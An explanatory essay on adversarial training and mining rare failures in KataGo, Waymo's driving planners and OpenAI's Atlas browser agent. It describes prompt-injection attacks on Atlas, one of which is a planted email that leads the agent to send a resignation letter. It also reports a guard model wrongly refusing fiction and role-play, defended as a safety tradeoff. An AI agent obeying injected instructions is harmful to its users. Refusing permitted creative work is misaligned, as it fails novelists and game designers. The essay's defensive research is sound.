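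Peng and colleagues report only a small rise in refusals for their retrained guard. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level, which makes comparing attack success fairer. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, and they acknowledge that the guard may have learned what that collection looks like. The collection's compilers had also filtered out inappropriate content, so it probably contains few of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a guard is most likely to block.

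The evidence for Gemini is less direct. Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, and conclude that adversarial training need not make a model less useful. The leaderboard doesn't measure how often a model ignores an instruction in an email that the user wanted it to follow. Shi and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the warning, since a user may have good reasons to ask the model to send private information to someone they trust.

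*CHASE* reports that its trained model wrongly refused harmless requests mainly when they involved fiction, role-play or games. Most jailbreaks use the same framing, and the paper cites a finding that 98% of those collected from real users involve some kind of pretending. The model had learned to treat the framing itself as a warning sign. The paper defends the wrongful refusals as a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but they mostly affect particular users, such as novelists and game designers, and would barely change an average refusal rate over ordinary requests.

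## Evidence from deployed systems

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the inputs, so the results don't show how often a failure would occur in use. A deployed system receives inputs as often as they really occur. It may also face opponents who study each new version and look for attacks that still work.

Retraining a system on rare, hard inputs can raise its overall failure rate even if it fails less often on those inputs. Suppose one driving scene in 100 is hard, and retraining on hard scenes cuts the failure rate in them from 20% to 10% but raises it in all other scenes from 1% to 1.2%. The overall failure rate rises from 1.19% to 1.29%, although a test on hard scenes alone would show a large improvement.

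Data from deployed systems usually lack a comparison group, however. A company that retrains a model may change its maps, rules or monitoring at the same time, and traffic and attackers change too. Failures can also stop for a while by chance. Even if retraining did nothing, a fleet that averages one failure of a certain kind per million miles has about a 37% chance of driving the next million miles without one, and about a 5% chance of driving the next three million without one. Running the old and new models side by side, on randomly chosen cars or on the same recorded inputs, would solve much of this problem, but it would not reveal failures that nobody notices, such as a successful attack that leaves no trace.

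### KataGo and the cyclic attack

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than the best humans and learns mainly by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

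Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group of the opponent's stones with a ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo's network rates this ring as safe until it is too late to save it, so the opponent could surround and capture it. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, but it loses to amateur players, who can easily avoid the trap by capturing the small group first.

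In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions based on this "cyclic" attack. They later added positions that online players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played on from each position and learned from its own search and the game's result, so nobody had to label the right moves.

This worked well against the old attack. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original opponent. The two research teams then trained new opponents against the defended networks, mostly by continuing to train an earlier opponent. The table shows the results, with every opponent using 600 visits per move. The last column compares the computation used to train each opponent with the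 total used to train KataGo.

| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Opponent's wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
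| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack exploits a different kind of weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, after which it appears able to take one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the opponent's stones that should have died survives.

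In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both opponents that had beaten the December network. The May 2024 network trained on these positions but still lost most of its games to another cyclic attack. The loss rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75%, but each network faced a different opponent, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The defence had some value, since the undefended network lost 72% of its games even at 10 million visits, while the defended networks lost a smaller share with far less search.

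People can use the new attacks too. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attack on the May 2024 network and used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, after two failed attempts.

These win rates come from researchers' experiments on a publicly released program, so they don't measure how often ordinary users beat it this way. There was no matching version of KataGo trained without the added positions for comparison. Between 2022 and 2024 the program also played many more ordinary games and moved to a new network design, and Tseng and colleagues did not test the last network from before the change in training. The added positions are still the most likely reason the old attack stopped working, because such rings are very rare in KataGo's ordinary games.

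### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The added positions made up a tiny share of KataGo's training, so a larger share might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by starting from the undefended 2022 network and alternating between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The team then trained the opponent against the updated KataGo.

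With at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat the opponent it had trained against and every earlier opponent. The new versions did not forget old attacks, probably because their training data still included games from every earlier round. Image classifiers did forget old attacks when researchers added attack types one at a time.

However, the ninth version lost 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536, to an opponent that the team then trained against it. Another new opponent, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. More search therefore protected KataGo well from the second opponent but poorly from the first. Both opponents used cyclic attacks that differed from the earlier ones in ways a person would consider minor.

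The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the ninth version in 66% of games. This is equivalent to a loss of clean accuracy, and a developer whose users want the strongest possible analysis might not accept it.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a way to produce many different attacks with less computation might eventually make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Their experiments support the claim about fixed attacks much better than the suggestion that full robustness could be reached this way.

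David Wu, who created KataGo, is less hopeful. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in the number of empty points around them, and in the groups inside and outside them, which makes far too many combinations to cover by hand. Wu says people often grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of most combinations.

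A different network design may help, but the evidence is weak. KataGo's network mostly processes the board in small neighbourhoods, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two designs and lowered the estimated success of the cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 recorded games by the original attacker, so it resembles a test on a fixed adversarial set. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program that used only a transformer, and a newly trained opponent beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

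### Mining rare scenes from driving records

A driverless car's surroundings vary enormously, but they seldom change in response to its weaknesses. The main difficulty is finding the scenes useful for training among millions of dull ones. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described one method in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), a study of planners, the software that decides how a car should move. In about half of a random sample of the company's recordings, the car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but were not necessarily close enough to matter.

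Their method finds difficult scenes in five steps.

1. The team cuts recorded drives into ten-second segments.
2. Engineers replay segments in simulation with a planner under development in control of the car. They record any collision or near miss that the planner causes. Waymo already runs such simulations to test its planners.
3. The team trains a network to predict these failures from the recorded segment alone, using about 5,600 failures and 80,000 simulations without one.
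4. This network gives a difficulty score to each of more than 5 million new segments, from over 14,000 hours of driving. The team sorts them into ten equal groups by score.
5. A new planner learns to imitate the recorded driving, with hard segments appearing more often than they do on the road.

The method relies on the assumption that scenes where earlier planners failed will also be hard for the new one. It requires neither real crashes nor simulation of the new planner on every segment.

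The researchers tried several mixtures of segments. The gradual mixture starts with all ten groups equally common, then shifts toward the hard groups until the hardest tenth supplies about a third of the training samples and the easiest tenth about 1%. The table gives results on 20,000 randomly chosen segments, which reflect how often each kind of scene occurs. A failure is a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route. Progress is the distance the planner covered along the route, as a share of the distance in the recording.

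| Training segments | Collisions | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Mixture with over half from the hardest tenth | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual mixture | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so recording more ordinary driving would probably have helped little. The gradual mixture reduced collisions and departures from the route by about a seventh compared with training on all the data. The drop in overall failures is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

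The two mixtures with the most hard segments did best on the hardest tenth of the test scenes and on a separate set of very hard scenes. On easy scenes, they did no better than training on a random tenth of the training data, and often worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route. Training on only the hardest 1% raised the overall failure rate to 3.66%. The gradual mixture gained less on hard scenes but did well on easy ones.

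Bronstein and colleagues also tried updating the mixture during training, based on which groups the planner was handling worst. The best version had a collision rate of 1.06% and a failure rate of 2.88%, within the uncertainty of the simpler mixtures' results. Hard road scenes seem to stay hard from one planner to the next, so a difficulty score computed once remains useful, whereas in adversarial training the attacks must be recomputed.

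All these results come from simulations in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The team ran a further test in busier scenes, with simulated drivers who could react. The planner trained on the mixture that drew over half its segments from the hardest tenth failed in 2.13% of scenes, compared with 3.05% for the one trained on a random tenth. But it also made less progress (75.5% versus 84.6%), so it may have avoided some failures by driving more slowly. The training and test scenes came from the same fleet, so the study doesn't test kinds of scene that the fleet had never recorded.

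### Waymo's freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News reported in *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

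Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

The DMV established what the cars did, but not why. The cars might have failed to detect the closure, detected it and planned badly, or followed a map that did not show it. It is also unclear whether such closures were rare in the training data, or whether Waymo had trained on them with a method like the one in its 2022 study. The suspension is therefore not evidence that training on rare scenes failed.

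According to Technopolis News, Waymo had taken unspecified corrective steps after similar incidents on May 18, but the DMV noted that the problem persisted despite those steps and an earlier restriction. The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

Waymo also publishes comparisons of its cars with human drivers, and these have generally found fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars.

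Such a result is compatible with the suspension, because a count of injury crashes excludes cars that enter a closure without hurting anyone, and a fleet-wide average can hide a serious problem in an uncommon setting. The result compares the cars with human drivers, so it can help show whether the cars are safer than people, but not whether training on difficult scenes made them safer. To test that, Waymo would have to compare two versions of its software that differ only in their training scenes, as the 2022 study did in simulation.

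### Retraining a browser agent

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, has an agent that can read pages, click and type for a user, which exposes it to injected instructions on any page or in any email it opens. Fortune (2025) reported that people were sharing successful attacks on social media within days of Atlas's launch. One attack hid a command in a web page's buttons. When the agent clicked a button, it could copy a malicious link to the user's clipboard, where the user might later paste it.

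OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for prompt injection attacks on the Atlas agent and retrains the agent to resist them. A language model trained with reinforcement learning acts as the attacker. Before settling on an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

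When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve other safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions given to the model. The company says it can feed attacks seen in real use into the same process.

In one example from OpenAI, an attacker planted an email containing instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI used this attack to harden Atlas and had already released a newly trained version of the agent to all users.

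The example shows that the automated attacker can find a realistic failure. OpenAI also reports that the attacker found strategies that did not appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through hundreds of steps. But OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after retraining, for either old or new attacks, so its claims that the process improves robustness and can "materially reduce real-world risk" are plausible but unproven. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published success rates for new attacks on the retrained Gemini model.

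Even with such figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of retraining from that of the other safeguards, because OpenAI improves them together. A count of attacks on users would not isolate that effect either, since it would depend on how many people attempt attacks and how many successful ones go unnoticed. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and writes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

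### Varied surroundings and responsive opponents

Suppose each of these systems has a weakness that affects one ordinary input in a million. A self-driving car will fail at about that rate, because road hazards such as traffic cones aren't placed to exploit the weakness, but a Go opponent who knows the weakness can steer game after game towards it. This is how KataGo could be superhuman in ordinary play and still lose 97% of its games to a program that amateurs can beat.

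Most web pages that OpenAI's browser agent reads were written without it in mind, but an attacker who finds one working injection can place it on many pages and use it until OpenAI notices. OpenAI can search for injections before release and has better access to the model, but attackers can test each new version after it is released.

Collecting failures is more likely to help in driving than in defending against attackers, because fixing one kind of scene removes some real risk and does not make the remaining weaknesses more common. But a company that expands to freeways or new cities changes how often its cars meet each kind of scene, and a person can deliberately obstruct a car. Old driving records may then be a poor guide to the next failure.

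Driving needs a test on a large random sample of new scenes, with results on hard scenes also reported separately, while Go and the browser agent need tests with adaptive attacks. KataGo is the most informative of the three cases about opponents who respond, because it was tested with adaptive attacks over several rounds of repair.
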